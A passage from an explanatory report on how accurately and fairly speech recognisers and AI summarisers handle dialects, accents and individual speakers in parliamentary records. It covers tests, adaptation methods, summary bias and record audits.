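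The systems also mixed Bokmål and Nynorsk. NB-Whisper sometimes wrote words or even a whole passage in Bokmål when set to Nynorsk, especially for people whose dialects are close to Bokmål. A version that shortens speech wrote Nynorsk when set to Bokmål. An automatic score for meaning would probably miss these errors, because the sentence means the same in both, but an editor would still need to correct them for a member who has chosen Nynorsk. OpenAI's Whisper wrote so much invented text and Bokmål that Solberg and colleagues considered it unusable for Nynorsk.

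Other errors did change the meaning. A speaker said that it doesn't matter if one lives in Kautokeino, a municipality in the far north. Google's newer system wrote *du* ("you") instead of *det* ("it"), so the sentence began with "you don't matter". It also changed Kautokeino to *kautskyen*, which isn't a place.

People talking over each other caused more difficulty than dialect did, raising error rates by 11 to 25 points, depending on the system. Nearly all the systems made fewer errors for women than for men, as in most of the tests in other languages.

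The Library was testing its own products, and Solberg had led the work on the larger parliamentary corpus and advised NB-Whisper's developers. The report discloses these ties. It also says that NB-Whisper's training data may have included audio from some of the test programmes, though not paired with the test's transcripts, and that training on broadcasts probably gave it an advantage. The test left out people with foreign accents, so it can't show how accurately the systems would transcribe an immigrant member or witness. The systems date from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

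### What does the Storting use?

In September 2020 the Storting signed a contract worth 8.9 million kroner with Dictus, a Danish company, for software to help produce its official record. According to Stortinget's *Procurement of Talk-to-text System for Storitinget (the Norwegian Parliament)* (2020), the system had to improve with use and be able to learn from the parliamentary corpus, which the Library was still building. The Storting wanted to produce a record of about the same quality with less work, and expected to start using the system about a year later.

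The project also aimed to make the language material it developed available to everyone. This is sensible for a small language, because other public bodies can use recordings and transcripts that one parliament has paid for. The contract notice doesn't mention equal accuracy across dialects, though the full tender documents may have covered it.

It isn't clear whether the Storting still uses Dictus's system in 2026 or has moved to NB-Whisper or something else. It still pays people to work on text. Stortinget's *Procurement of text services* (2024) covers transcripts of audio files, quality assurance and proofreading in both written standards, but the notice's description doesn't link this work to the record of debates.

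Whichever recogniser the Storting uses, a good result on the 2017 and 2018 debates may not hold for today's members. Nearly half of those who took their seats after the 2025 election were new, according to the parliamentary administration's annual report (Stortingets administrasjon, *Årsrapport 2025*). A recogniser trained on older debates may handle their dialects, but its training data probably includes few of their voices. The Storting could test whether this matters by comparing error rates for new and returning members from the same region.

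## What can local training fail to fix?

Training a recogniser on local speech usually lowers its error rate, as it did for all twelve dialect areas in Norway. But part of the drop may come from matching the style of the reference transcripts rather than recognising more of the dialect. Training can also damage abilities the system had before, and people with few recordings have little influence on the result.

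### Phone calls from two parts of Scotland

In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 for two public services. One is a charity in north-east Scotland that advises callers on matters such as debt and benefits, and the other is a housing association in the south-east. The researchers trained one version on 47 hours of the charity's calls and another on 46 hours of the housing association's. They tested both versions on about five hours of calls from each service and on studio recordings of people from the British Isles reading sentences aloud.

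| Version | Studio sentences | North-east calls | South-east calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Whisper | 3.6% | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| Trained on north-east calls | 4.0% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| Trained on south-east calls | 4.0% | 30.8% | 17.3% |

Each version worked best for the region it was trained on, cutting the error rate by 29% in the north-east and 22% in the south-east. Each also cut the error rate in the other region by 6% to 8%. Torgbi and colleagues suggest that the two dialects share some features. But both sets of recordings are phone calls between a member of the public and an adviser, so some of this smaller improvement may have nothing to do with dialect.

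The choice of training region strongly affects fairness. With untrained Whisper, the error rate was 11.4 percentage points higher for the north-east calls. If both services used the version trained in the north-east, the gap would shrink to 3.2 points. If both used the south-eastern version, it would grow to 13.5 points, even though transcripts for both regions would improve. A parliament that trains mainly on recordings from one part of the country could widen the gap between its members in the same way, and members would be unlikely to complain because their own drafts would have improved.

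The trained versions recognised some local speech that untrained Whisper got wrong. They wrote "female" where Whisper had "email", and the north-eastern version wrote the place name "Cambuslang" where Whisper had "canvas lying". But they also made new mistakes with ordinary phrases in the studio recordings. "Mutually assured destruction" became "neutrally assured destruction", "Courtney" became "court name", and "snowing in Copenhagen" became "now ending in Copenhagen". Torgbi and colleagues think the training made the system rely more on sounds and less on context. When the decoder uses context to favour likely words, it can get a dialect speaker's words wrong, but it also avoids errors like these.

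This damage hardly shows in the error rate on the studio sentences, which rose by less than half a point. That difference disappeared when the researchers standardised spacing, spelling and dates. They also classed it as trivial when the south-eastern version wrote "10.30 pm" for "half past 10". The speaker hadn't said whether it was morning or evening, so in an official record the "pm" would be an invented detail.

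### A better score without a better ear for dialect

In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, Akeret (2026) trained the same Whisper model on 1,367 hours of Swiss speech with Standard German text. Most of the speech came from television with professional subtitles, and some came from the Bernese parliament. On a separate test of 5,750 sentences in dialects from across German-speaking Switzerland, the error rate fell from 28.6% to 25.6%. Training beyond the first 785 hours brought no further improvement.

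Akeret then trained a fresh copy of Whisper on the test data, with no other Swiss German. On 200 of the test sentences, the error rate fell from 25.7% to 13.9%. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes the recordings and reference texts later used to test it. About 13 hours of contaminated training data lowered the error rate by nearly 12 points, four times as much as 1,367 hours of other Swiss German speech did.

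Akeret's explanation is that the system learned the conventions of the reference text. Swiss German has only one past tense, for example, while Standard German has two, so the dialect for "did" can correctly be written as *hat gemacht* or *machte*. If the reference uses *machte*, a system that writes *hat gemacht* gets two errors. A system can improve its score by learning which form the reference usually uses, without recognising any more of the dialect.

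The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the system could have memorised the 200 sentences. Akeret also exaggerates the contrast by putting the gain from the 1,367 hours at 0.08 points. That figure comes from comparing untrained Whisper's score on the 200 sentences, which are easier than average, with the trained version's score on all 5,750. On the full test, the gain was 3 points.

Plüss, Deriu and colleagues (2023), in *STT4SG-350*, trained a different recogniser on 239 hours of speech from volunteers who translated written Standard German sentences into their own dialect. It had an error rate of 19.9% on the public part of the test that Akeret used, without having trained on it. That is lower than Akeret's 25.6%, which Akeret believes is the best uncontaminated result. The test's makers had also asked people to translate Standard German sentences, so the 2023 system may have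 benefited from a similar style. It may also have learned more about the dialects, because its training data had equal amounts from seven regions. The two scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Separating errors from differences of style

To find out how many of the remaining errors were real, Akeret wrote a program that sorts each transcribed sentence into a category, such as correct, different in style, partly wrong or wrong. It follows fixed rules about word forms, similar sounds and dialect synonyms. About 13.8 percentage points of the 25.6% error rate came from sentences that were wrong or partly wrong, and 11.3 from sentences that were correct or differed only in style.

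The idea is useful for any parliament that writes dialect in a standard language, but this version has several weaknesses. The program sorts whole sentences, so if a sentence has one misheard word and three harmless changes, all four count as genuine errors. Akeret checked only 60 sentences by hand and found that 40% of those marked "partly wrong" differed only in style. Correcting for such mistakes lowers the genuine error rate to 8.5%. But this rate doesn't account for real errors that the program accepted as style, which could easily include a change from "you" to "he".

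Akeret also compares the 13.8%, which excludes differences of style, with rival systems' full error rates of about 17%. The split covers only trained versions of Whisper, not the untrained one, so nobody can tell whether the 3-point improvement came from recognising more dialect or from matching the reference's style more closely.

### What a system learns from a published record

Many parliaments have thousands of hours of recordings with published text, which makes the official record the obvious training material. That record can omit words the speaker said. *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?* (Dolev, Lutz and Aepli, 2024) gives an example from the Bernese parliament, where a member said "und das isch schlächt" ("and that is bad") and the record has "Das ist schlecht", without the "and". Whisper correctly wrote "Und das ist schlecht", but its error rate was 33% because the extra word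 counted as an error against a three-word reference.

On a test made from the Bernese record, Whisper without local training had an error rate of 29.5%, while a recogniser trained on the record had 23.7%. The recogniser that Plüss and colleagues trained on volunteers' speech had a rate of 30.2%, although it did well on other collections. Dolev and colleagues suggest that systems trained on the record may have learned the ways it departs from what was said. Some of the difference in error rates must come from Bernese pronunciation and the vocabulary of debates, so the share due to the record's house style is unknown.

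Akeret's results are similar. Training Whisper only on 202 hours of the Bernese record raised its error rate on the 200 sentences from 25.7% to 27.1%. Yet a language model classified 78.5% of the transcripts as having the right meaning, close to the best result at any stage of that experiment. The error rate probably rose partly because the record and the test follow different conventions.

Leaving out an "and" is harmless, but a system might also learn to remove words that qualify a claim, which is more serious. Editors at Westminster have often deleted hedges, so a recogniser trained on decades of Hansard might omit "I think" or "as far as I know" from a draft. If editors missed the omission and the parliament trained the next version on the published text, that version would learn from the omission too.

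A test based on the published record wouldn't detect this, because it would count the omission as correct. The parliament would need some exact transcripts that it never uses for training.

*Swedish Whispers* (Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues, 2025) describes how the National Library of Sweden trained Whisper on nearly 22,000 hours of Riksdag debates, matched with the official record, and on about 34,000 hours with subtitles. Swedish television subtitles tend to condense what people say. On three other collections of recordings, the largest version's average error rate was 47% lower than that of OpenAI's version, but the library gives no results by dialect.

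The library selected its training material by comparing the official text with machine transcripts of the recordings. Only about 5,100 of the 22,000 hours from the Riksdag passed the stricter comparison for the last stage of training. As with the Bernese and Norwegian collections, this selection may have removed speech in difficult dialects, a risk that Vesterbacka and colleagues acknowledge. They added recordings made to document dialects, but these made up only 54 of more than 56,000 hours.

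Training on this scale is also expensive. The largest Swedish model took 3,100 hours on a supercomputer node with four graphics processors. Akeret's model took about 73 hours on a desktop machine that costs around 4,800 Swiss francs. A small parliament could therefore afford the computing, but good transcripts are likely to cost more.

### Adding to a system without overwriting it

Fine-tuning a neural network changes the numbers that produced its earlier abilities. If the new recordings contain no examples of some task, nothing in the training preserves the system's ability to do it. Researchers call the resulting loss "catastrophic forgetting". Dolev and colleagues decided not to fine-tune Whisper, partly because an earlier attempt with Swiss German had made it worse in this way.

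Some of Akeret's early trained versions of Whisper stopped recognising silence. Given a silent recording, Whisper without local training assigned a probability of more than 90% to its "no speech" marker, but a trained version assigned only 8.8%. The training clips began with speech almost at once, while the test clips typically began with about two seconds of silence. The trained version filled these seconds with common phrases from its training, such as *Es ist* ("It is"). Akeret solved the problem by making smaller adjustments to the network. A parliament that cut its training clips tightly around each speech could cause the same fault.

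One way to limit forgetting is to leave the original network unchanged and train a small add-on. The usual method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A network consists largely of matrices, which are tables of numbers. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two much thinner matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

new W = W + α × B × A

The number α controls how strongly the add-on affects the system. In the small version of Whisper, a typical W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or about 590,000 numbers. When B and A are 16 numbers wide, the add-on has about 25,000 numbers, or 4% as many as W.

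Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, made one add-on for each of six groups of non-native English speakers, whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. Each add-on needed less than three hours of sentences read aloud by three people. The researchers then averaged the six, so that the system could transcribe speakers whose accents had not been identified.

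| Training | Non-native speakers | Native speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 5.8% | 8.0 points |
| Whole system | 12.2% | 7.9% | 4.3 points |
| Add-ons, averaged | 11.8% | 5.8% | 6.0 points |

Training the whole system narrowed the gap between native and non-native speakers most, but largely by making native speakers' transcripts worse. The add-ons gave non-native speakers better transcripts without worsening those of native speakers. A parliament that judged the two methods only by the size of the gap would choose the one that was worse for both groups.

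Using only the add-on for a speaker's own accent had a higher error rate than averaging all six. Giving that add-on half the weight and dividing the rest among the others worked best. Accents share features, and three people are too few to represent an accent.

The researchers also tested the system on accents missing from its training data by leaving out each accent in turn. Training the whole system then gave worse results than no training, while the add-ons still helped with every missing accent except Hindi. This matters because a parliament can't predict which accents its witnesses will have.

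### Lists of local names

A parliament can also improve how its recogniser handles names without retraining it for each debate. Staff compile a list of villages, people and organisations likely to come up. Software converts each entry into a vector, and the decoder can then output a whole entry as if it were an ordinary word in its vocabulary. Staff can prepare this list before the debate, whereas the language model in Bern took names from a finished record.

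In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) tested this method with Whisper on recordings that included companies' calls with investors. These are the error rates in those calls for rare words, mostly names and technical terms.

| List | Error rate for rare words |
|---|---|
| No list | 18.7% |
| The right words only | 9.8% |
| The right words and 250 others | 11.2% |
| 250 other words, the right ones missing | 29.0% |

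The last row shows that members whose words are missing from the list could be worse off. If the list has every minister and every large town but omits the villages in one member's constituency, the recogniser might replace a village's name with one from the list, and that member would get a worse draft than with no list. Errors on all other words also rose slightly, from 12.7% to 13.9%. A second method was less accurate when the list was complete (11.7%) but safer when the right words were missing (22.0%), so it may suit a parliament that can't keep its list up to date.

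The newest recognisers accept a word list as part of a written instruction, but they handle long lists badly. On YouTube recordings, Qwen3-ASR's error rate for rare words was 57% without a list, 25% with a list of only the right words, and 48% when the list also included 250 others. Whisper accepts written text too, but treats it as a transcript of the preceding speech. According to *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025), giving Whisper a word list instead helps with rare words but can increase errors elsewhere.

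Names that aren't pronounced as they're spelled need more work. "Milngavie", a town near Glasgow, sounds like "mull-guy", so its spelling is little help to the recogniser. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a solution in which people add the system's misspellings of a name to the list, each paired with the correct spelling. Editors correct these mistakes anyway, so a parliament could collect them with little extra work. But this helps only after the system has got a name wrong, and editors will have corrected the names in a new member's constituency less often.

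### A few sentences from the speaker

Another method gives the recogniser some examples of a person's speech just before it transcribes them. It leaves the network unchanged and works like this:

1. Staff choose a few short recordings of the speaker and transcribe them accurately.
2. Software joins these recordings to the new one, so that the system receives a single piece of audio.
3. The decoder starts with the transcripts of the examples already in place, as if it had just written them.
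4. It continues with the new speech, and its predictions now take the examples into account.

*In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2026) tested in-context adaptation on six recognisers with non-native speakers reading English aloud, and all six improved. Whisper's error rate fell from 7.8% to 6.7% with four random examples from the same speaker, and to 6.0% when software first made a rough draft of the new sentence and used it to find examples with similar words.

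The gains were smaller for spontaneous speech in meetings, which is closer to committee work. One system copied so much text from the examples that its error rate rose sharply when it used a variant of the method that alternates recordings and transcripts. In a parliament, such copying could put a sentence from a member's old speech into the draft of a new one. Whisper's thirty-second window also limits the method, because it must hold both the examples and the new speech.

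Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, gave Microsoft's Phi-4 system up to twelve examples, about 50 seconds of speech. Error rates fell by 1.2 percentage points on average, or about a fifth. The researchers present the method as a way to make speech recognition fairer, but it widened the gap between two groups of speakers in their tests. The error rate fell from 2.5% to 1.6% in a collection of mostly American speakers, but only from 6.5% to 6.2% for non-native speakers reading the same kind of sentences. The difference between the two error rates rose from 4.0 to 4.6 points, and their ratio from 2.6 to 3.9.

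Results also varied between groups of non-native speakers. Twelve examples cut the error rate for Hindi speakers from 4.0% to 3.5%, but the rate for Mandarin speakers rose from 7.4% to 7.7%. A large average gain for Spanish speakers in the United States was mostly due to one speaker, whose error rate fell from 64% to 41%. Using a single example often increased errors, and for Vietnamese speakers the rate rose from 11% to 17%. A parliament that tried the method with one sentence per member could easily make its drafts worse.

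A minute of carefully transcribed speech from each member would be enough. Witnesses have no stored recordings, but they may not need any, because with ten to twelve examples, sentences from another person with the same accent worked about as well as the speaker's own. Staff could also transcribe a witness's first minute by hand and use it for the rest of the session. The examples tested all came from people reading aloud, so a parliament should try the method on real evidence sessions before relying on it.

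### Speakers with few recorded hours

Local training depends on recordings, and members have very different amounts. A minister may have hundreds of hours in the archive, a newly elected member a few minutes and a witness none. Training normally adjusts the system to reduce its average loss:

average loss = (loss on passage 1 + loss on passage 2 + … + loss on passage N) / N

The loss is high when the system gives the correct text a low probability. Suppose members with a certain accent account for 1% of the passages, and the loss is the same for everyone at first. An adjustment that raises the loss by 50% for these members and lowers it by 1% for everyone else still reduces the average by about half a per cent, so training pushes the system towards that adjustment.

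Balanced sampling gives each group the same share of the training data. Plüss and colleagues randomly chose speakers from six dialect regions until each region had about as much recorded speech as the seventh, which had the least. This left 33 to 35 hours per region, although the largest region has about sixteen times as many German speakers as the smallest. They also limited how much any one person could record. In an earlier Swiss collection with about 4,000 speakers, three people had made 23% of the recordings. A few party leaders could similarly dominate a parliament's archive.

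Plüss and colleagues balanced their training data by leaving out 37 of 276 hours, mostly from the better-represented regions, and they had to work hard to recruit people in Grisons and Valais. A parliament can't recruit more members with a rare accent. It could reuse recordings of the few it has during training, but the system might then learn those voices instead of the accent. Plüss and colleagues also don't compare balanced with unbalanced training, so their good overall results don't prove that balancing made accuracy more equal across dialects.

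Developers can also change what training minimizes. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) compared several options on English conversations between people with 26 accents. One uses only the loss for the accent where it is highest at each point in training. Another combines this with the ordinary average loss and two terms that discourage the system from relying on features of particular groups or being overconfident.

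| Training of Whisper large | Average error rate | Gap between best and worst accent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 114.0 points |
| Ordinary average | 26.7% | 30.1 points |
| Worst accent only | 33.3% | 37.6 points |
| Combination | 24.1% | 30.8 points |

Ordinary training had by far the largest effect and removed most of the gap between accents, which originally exceeded 100 points because of inserted words. Concentrating on the worst accent did worse than ordinary training on both the average error and the gap. The combination lowered the average error by another 2.6 points but did not narrow the gap. With Seamless, a system from Meta, the combination helped nearly every accent, but not Urdu or Indian English.

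Small differences in the error gap between groups of speakers may also be due to chance. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the recordings, so repeating it with the same data produces a slightly different system. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measures this variation by training the same recogniser six times and comparing the gaps between groups. A parliament that retrained its system once and saw the gap narrow by a point couldn't tell whether the new method was responsible or whether the gap would widen again the next time the system was trained.

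## Do AI-written summaries of a debate give each speaker a fair share?

AI-written summaries often represent some speakers in a debate much better than others. In a test on European Parliament debates, most language models covered people who spoke near the beginning or end better than those in the middle, and the smaller models left out many middle speakers entirely. Even when the speech recogniser gets every word of a speech right, the model that writes the summary can still omit the speaker.

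This matters most where the summary is the record. City council minutes are official records of discussions, decisions and votes (*CitiLink-Minutes*, 2026). In the committees of Basel-Landschaft's parliament, the system normally deletes recordings after 90 days, and nobody could then restore a point that the minutes had omitted.

### How much space, and how accurate?

A speaker's share of coverage is

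words about the speaker / words about all speakers

Faithfulness to position is the proportion of statements attributed to a speaker that their speech supports. In an invented example, five members speak a total of 3,000 words about closing a hospital ward, and a language model writes a 200-word summary.

| Speaker | Position | Share of words spoken | Share of summary | Position in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
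| Minister | Close the ward now | 40% | 45% | Close it now |
| Opposition spokesperson | Keep it open | 25% | 30% | Keep it open |
| Opposition backbencher | Keep it open | 15% | 5% | Keep it open |
| Local member | Close it only if a bus runs to the next hospital | 10% | 0% | – |
| Independent | Close it in two years | 10% | 20% | Keep it open |

The summary gives the independent twice the space that their share of the words spoken would justify, but it misstates their position. It gives the backbencher only a third of the space their share would justify, though readers still learn what the backbencher thinks. The local member loses the most because no other speaker mentioned the bus.

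### Fifty debates in the European Parliament

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested five language models on 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches by 708 people. They chose old debates because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. For many readers, an AI summary could now be the only written account of a debate in a language they understand.

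The researchers measured how well a summary represented each speaker in three steps:

1. One of the five models summarised the debate.
2. Another model, Qwen3, received only the summary and a speaker's name, and extracted what that speaker had contributed.
3. Software compared this reconstruction with the original speech.

The comparison uses BERTScore, which matches pieces of one text with the pieces closest in meaning in the other. Precision is high when the speech supports what the reconstruction contains. Recall is high when the reconstruction contains most of the speech. The two combine into one score:

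score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low recall indicates omission, and low precision indicates misrepresentation. If Qwen3 found nothing about a speaker in a summary, the researchers set recall to 0 and precision to 1, since the summary had attributed nothing false to that person. Precision alone would therefore give a perfect score for a speaker who had been left out.

The researchers invented a debate to show why they scored each speaker separately. In it, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries.

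| Summary | Score for the whole text | Average score by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Scoring by speaker penalises the swap and the omission much more heavily. But an accurate paraphrase still scores only slightly better than a summary with two positions reversed, so the measure partly rewards keeping the speaker's wording. Small differences between groups of speakers therefore call for caution. The extraction step seems more reliable. Three experts checked what Qwen3 extracted for 30 speakers, and 96% of their judgements rated it accurate.

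### Speaking order

Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx + cx²)))

Here x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. For Claude Sonnet 4, a is −0.174, b is −4.410 and c is 3.311, which gives 0.46 at the start, 0.17 in the middle and 0.22 at the end. The table applies the published coefficients for all five models to two summary methods. In the one-step method, the model summarises the whole transcript at once. The two-level method is described below.

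| Model | One step: beginning | Middle | End | Two levels: beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

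Ministers and party spokespeople often speak early, and a human editor might also give them more space. But this can't fully explain the effect of speaking order, because the Claude models favoured early speakers while the two smallest models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late ones in the same debates.

The researchers added the instruction "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary," but it had no significant effect on any model's order bias.

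Hierarchical summarisation did help. In this method, the model first extracts the issue, position, arguments and proposals from the speeches, then combines these extracts into a summary. Using two levels reduced the differences between early, middle and late speakers for every model. Using one level was less reliable. According to the published coefficients, it raised Phi-4's score for speakers at the end to 0.55 but left the score for those in the middle at 0.08.

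Part of the improvement came from representing early speakers less well. With Claude Haiku 4.5, early speakers lost 0.09 while middle speakers gained only 0.03. The choice of model mattered more than the method, since GPT-5's one-step summaries represented middle speakers better than any other model's two-level summaries did.

### Language and political group

Speakers of languages with less text online had lower scores. This was clearest with the Claude models, where everyone who spoke a language other than English was at a disadvantage. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 represented speakers in the middle of the debate so poorly that no language difference was detectable among them. Hierarchical summarisation helped little or not at all. Speaking order had a larger effect than language throughout.

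The penalty remained even when the models worked from the official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations may have lost information, because the European Parliament often translated through a third language. The measure could also be responsible, because it always compared the English summary with the speech in its original language, using software that handles smaller languages less well. The sample also had few speeches in those languages.

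Left-of-centre groups got better scores than others in the Claude models' summaries. Phi-4 showed the same pattern, but only with hierarchical summarisation, because its one-step summaries left out too many people to show any party difference. The advantage was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries included more of what left-of-centre members said. The analysis accounted for speaking order but not for the length of speeches or the speaker's language, either of which might differ between parties.

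Summaries can tilt left or right depending on the model, so a parliament can't infer from one model which party another will favour. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave language models equal amounts of left, centre and right-leaning news. Most of their summaries over-represented the right, though those from the smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left. Centre views were consistently under-represented, making up between 4% and 22% of the output instead of a third.

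### Minority views and newer models

Summaries may also underrepresent speakers who hold unusual opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 language models on written opinions from Americans. For two questions, 1,000 people each gave an opinion and said whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. On tariffs, people who thought they were in the minority were represented less well in the summaries, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

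When the researchers divided opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the differences. But the scores came from a model the researchers trained on people's ratings, and its correlation with human judgements was only about 0.48.

That study found no meaningful effect of the order of opinions, possibly because its summaries didn't have to attribute views to named people, which is harder than reporting what a crowd thinks. But according to *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), Olabisi and Agrawal showed in 2024 that when tweets are ordered by dialect, a summary can favour whichever group comes first.

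Newer models may be less affected by the order of the material they are given. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by 2.1 percentage points depending on where the document was, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias. However, finding one answer is a different task from deciding which of 25 speakers to leave out of a summary.

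### What would a fair share be?

These comparisons show that summaries treat speakers differently, but not how much space each speaker ought to have. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) defines two standards. Equal representation gives each group the same amount of the summary, and proportional representation gives each group the share it has in the original. A third possibility is to state every distinct position once. In the hospital example, the 200 words would divide like this:

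| Speaker | Equal space | In proportion to speech | Each position once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Opposition spokesperson | 40 | 50 | 50, shared with the backbencher |
| Opposition backbencher | 40 | 30 | 50, shared with the spokesperson |
| Local member | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Independent | 40 | 20 | 50 |

Giving each speaker equal space in a summary protects people who speak briefly, but a member who makes one short interruption would get as much space as the minister who opens the debate.

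*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) mainly uses the proportional standard, because a summary should compress a text without changing its balance. In a parliament, this standard also respects the rules that give some members more time than others. However, it works poorly when one side repeats itself. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hotel where two-thirds of the reviews are positive and repeat the same points, while the negative third raises four different problems. A proportional summary has to repeat the praise and omit some of the problems. Ten members who repeat a party line could crowd out a colleague in the same way.

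Their alternative, equal coverage, measures how likely a sentence in the summary is to cover a speech from each group. One sentence can cover several speeches, so "both opposition members wanted to keep the ward open" counts for the backbencher as well as the spokesperson. They also check whether a system favours the same group across many summaries, since a system that leans left in one summary and right in the next is fairer overall than one that always leans left.

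A summary that states each position once is useful to readers who want to know the arguments, but it doesn't show how many people held each view. It also requires a judgement about which positions are distinct. A model could wrongly merge the position of the local member, who wants a bus provided before the ward closes, with that of the minister, who wants to close the ward immediately.

For minutes that serve as the record, the best standard seems to be to state every distinct position once and name everyone who held it. The minutes then need only list the backbencher by name, and they can't leave out the local member's point about the bus just because it took up only a tenth of the debate. A summary of who dominated the debate would need the proportional standard instead.

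### Parlex

The UK government uses a tool called Parlex to search and summarise what happens in Parliament. It works from the published Hansard and other parliamentary documents, but doesn't produce the official record. Civil servants use it to brief ministers, prepare for debates and gauge support for a bill. They can also subscribe to a daily summary on topics they choose.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes how its *Parlex* tool works in a transparency record. Software converts Hansard passages and the user's question into vectors and finds the passages closest to the question. OpenAI's GPT-4o then summarises these passages, with citations. The summary can therefore leave out a member's speech either because the search missed it or because GPT-4o omitted it.

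In the "model performance" section of the record, DSIT wrote in December 2025 that it was still carrying out user research and evaluation. The record gives no accuracy figures and mentions no comparison of how well the summaries cover different members or parties. DSIT acknowledges that summaries may be inaccurate or "miss crucial context", and lists regular quality checks, clear labels on AI text and links to sources as safeguards. Users should treat a summary as a starting point and verify it. The links only help them check what the summary contains, so they would have to read the debate to discover that it left out the local member.

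Parlex had about 400 registered pilot users at the time of that record. *Building better government*, a page from the government's Incubator for AI that was online in July 2026, reports over 700 active users. It mentions published evaluations of Consult, a tool for sorting responses to public consultations, but none of Parlex. The only results in *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*, another government page about Parlex, concern speed. Three users took one to three minutes to research a parliamentarian with Parlex, and estimated that it would have taken 30 to 60 minutes without it.

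According to that page, Parlex also offers insight into how Parliament might react to a new policy. The minister responsible described it more modestly, in a written answer reproduced in Murray (2025), in *Government*, as a search and analysis tool that involves no new forecasting system. Either way, a team that relies on the summary to judge opposition to a bill could be surprised by an objection that the summary omitted.

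### How a transcription error reaches the summary

Transcription errors don't always spoil a summary. In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) added increasing amounts of noise to recordings, transcribed them with Whisper and gave the transcripts to language models. The models tolerated a certain level of error, and getting names right usually mattered most. The word error rate couldn't predict how much worse a summary would be. The recordings used synthetic voices, so the experiment doesn't show whether the errors would do more harm to summaries of speakers with particular accents. But since recognisers make more errors with some accents, summaries of what those speakers said are based on less accurate transcripts.

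Mistakes about who spoke also carry over into summaries. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes how software can join one person's short remark to another's longer one, so that the summary attributes both to the same speaker.

Suppose a member says "I can't support closing the ward in Kirriemuir", and the recogniser produces "I can support closing the ward in Kerry Muir". An editor corrects the town but misses the lost negative, so the published record shows the member supporting the closure. A tool like Parlex finds the passage, and the language model adds the member to a list of supporters. An official who follows the advice to verify the summary opens the link and finds that it matches Hansard, and would have to check the recording to discover the mistake.

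If the editor had corrected the negative instead of the town's name, a search for Kirriemuir might not have found the speech, and the member's objection would be missing from the summary.

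## How can a record be audited for fairness between speakers?

An assembly can audit its record by making new transcripts of a random sample of its recordings and comparing them with both the machine's drafts and the published text. Staff already have the recordings, but they also need the unedited drafts, which are lost if editors type corrections over them. An outside researcher can usually get the recordings and the published record but not the drafts, so they can count the published errors but can't tell whether the software or an editor caused them.

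The work goes in this order:

1. Decide which groups to compare, and how large a gap would be too large.
2. Choose the speakers and draw passages from the recordings at random.
3. Transcribe the passages from the sound alone.
4. Score the draft and the published record against these transcripts.
5. Compare the groups, with a range of uncertainty for each gap.
6. Look for causes, publish the results and act on them.

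Auditors have to choose which groups to compare, and set the largest acceptable gap between them, before measuring any errors. If they compare twenty pairs of groups at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about one pair to differ by chance, even if there are no real differences. Auditors who set the limit after seeing the results may also be tempted to put it just above the gap they found.

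The example throughout is an invented assembly with invented figures. Of its 100 members, 60 speak with the accent of the capital, 32 speak with a northern accent, and 8 speak an island dialect. Its committees heard 500 witnesses last year, 80 of whom spoke in a second language.

### Choosing speakers and passages

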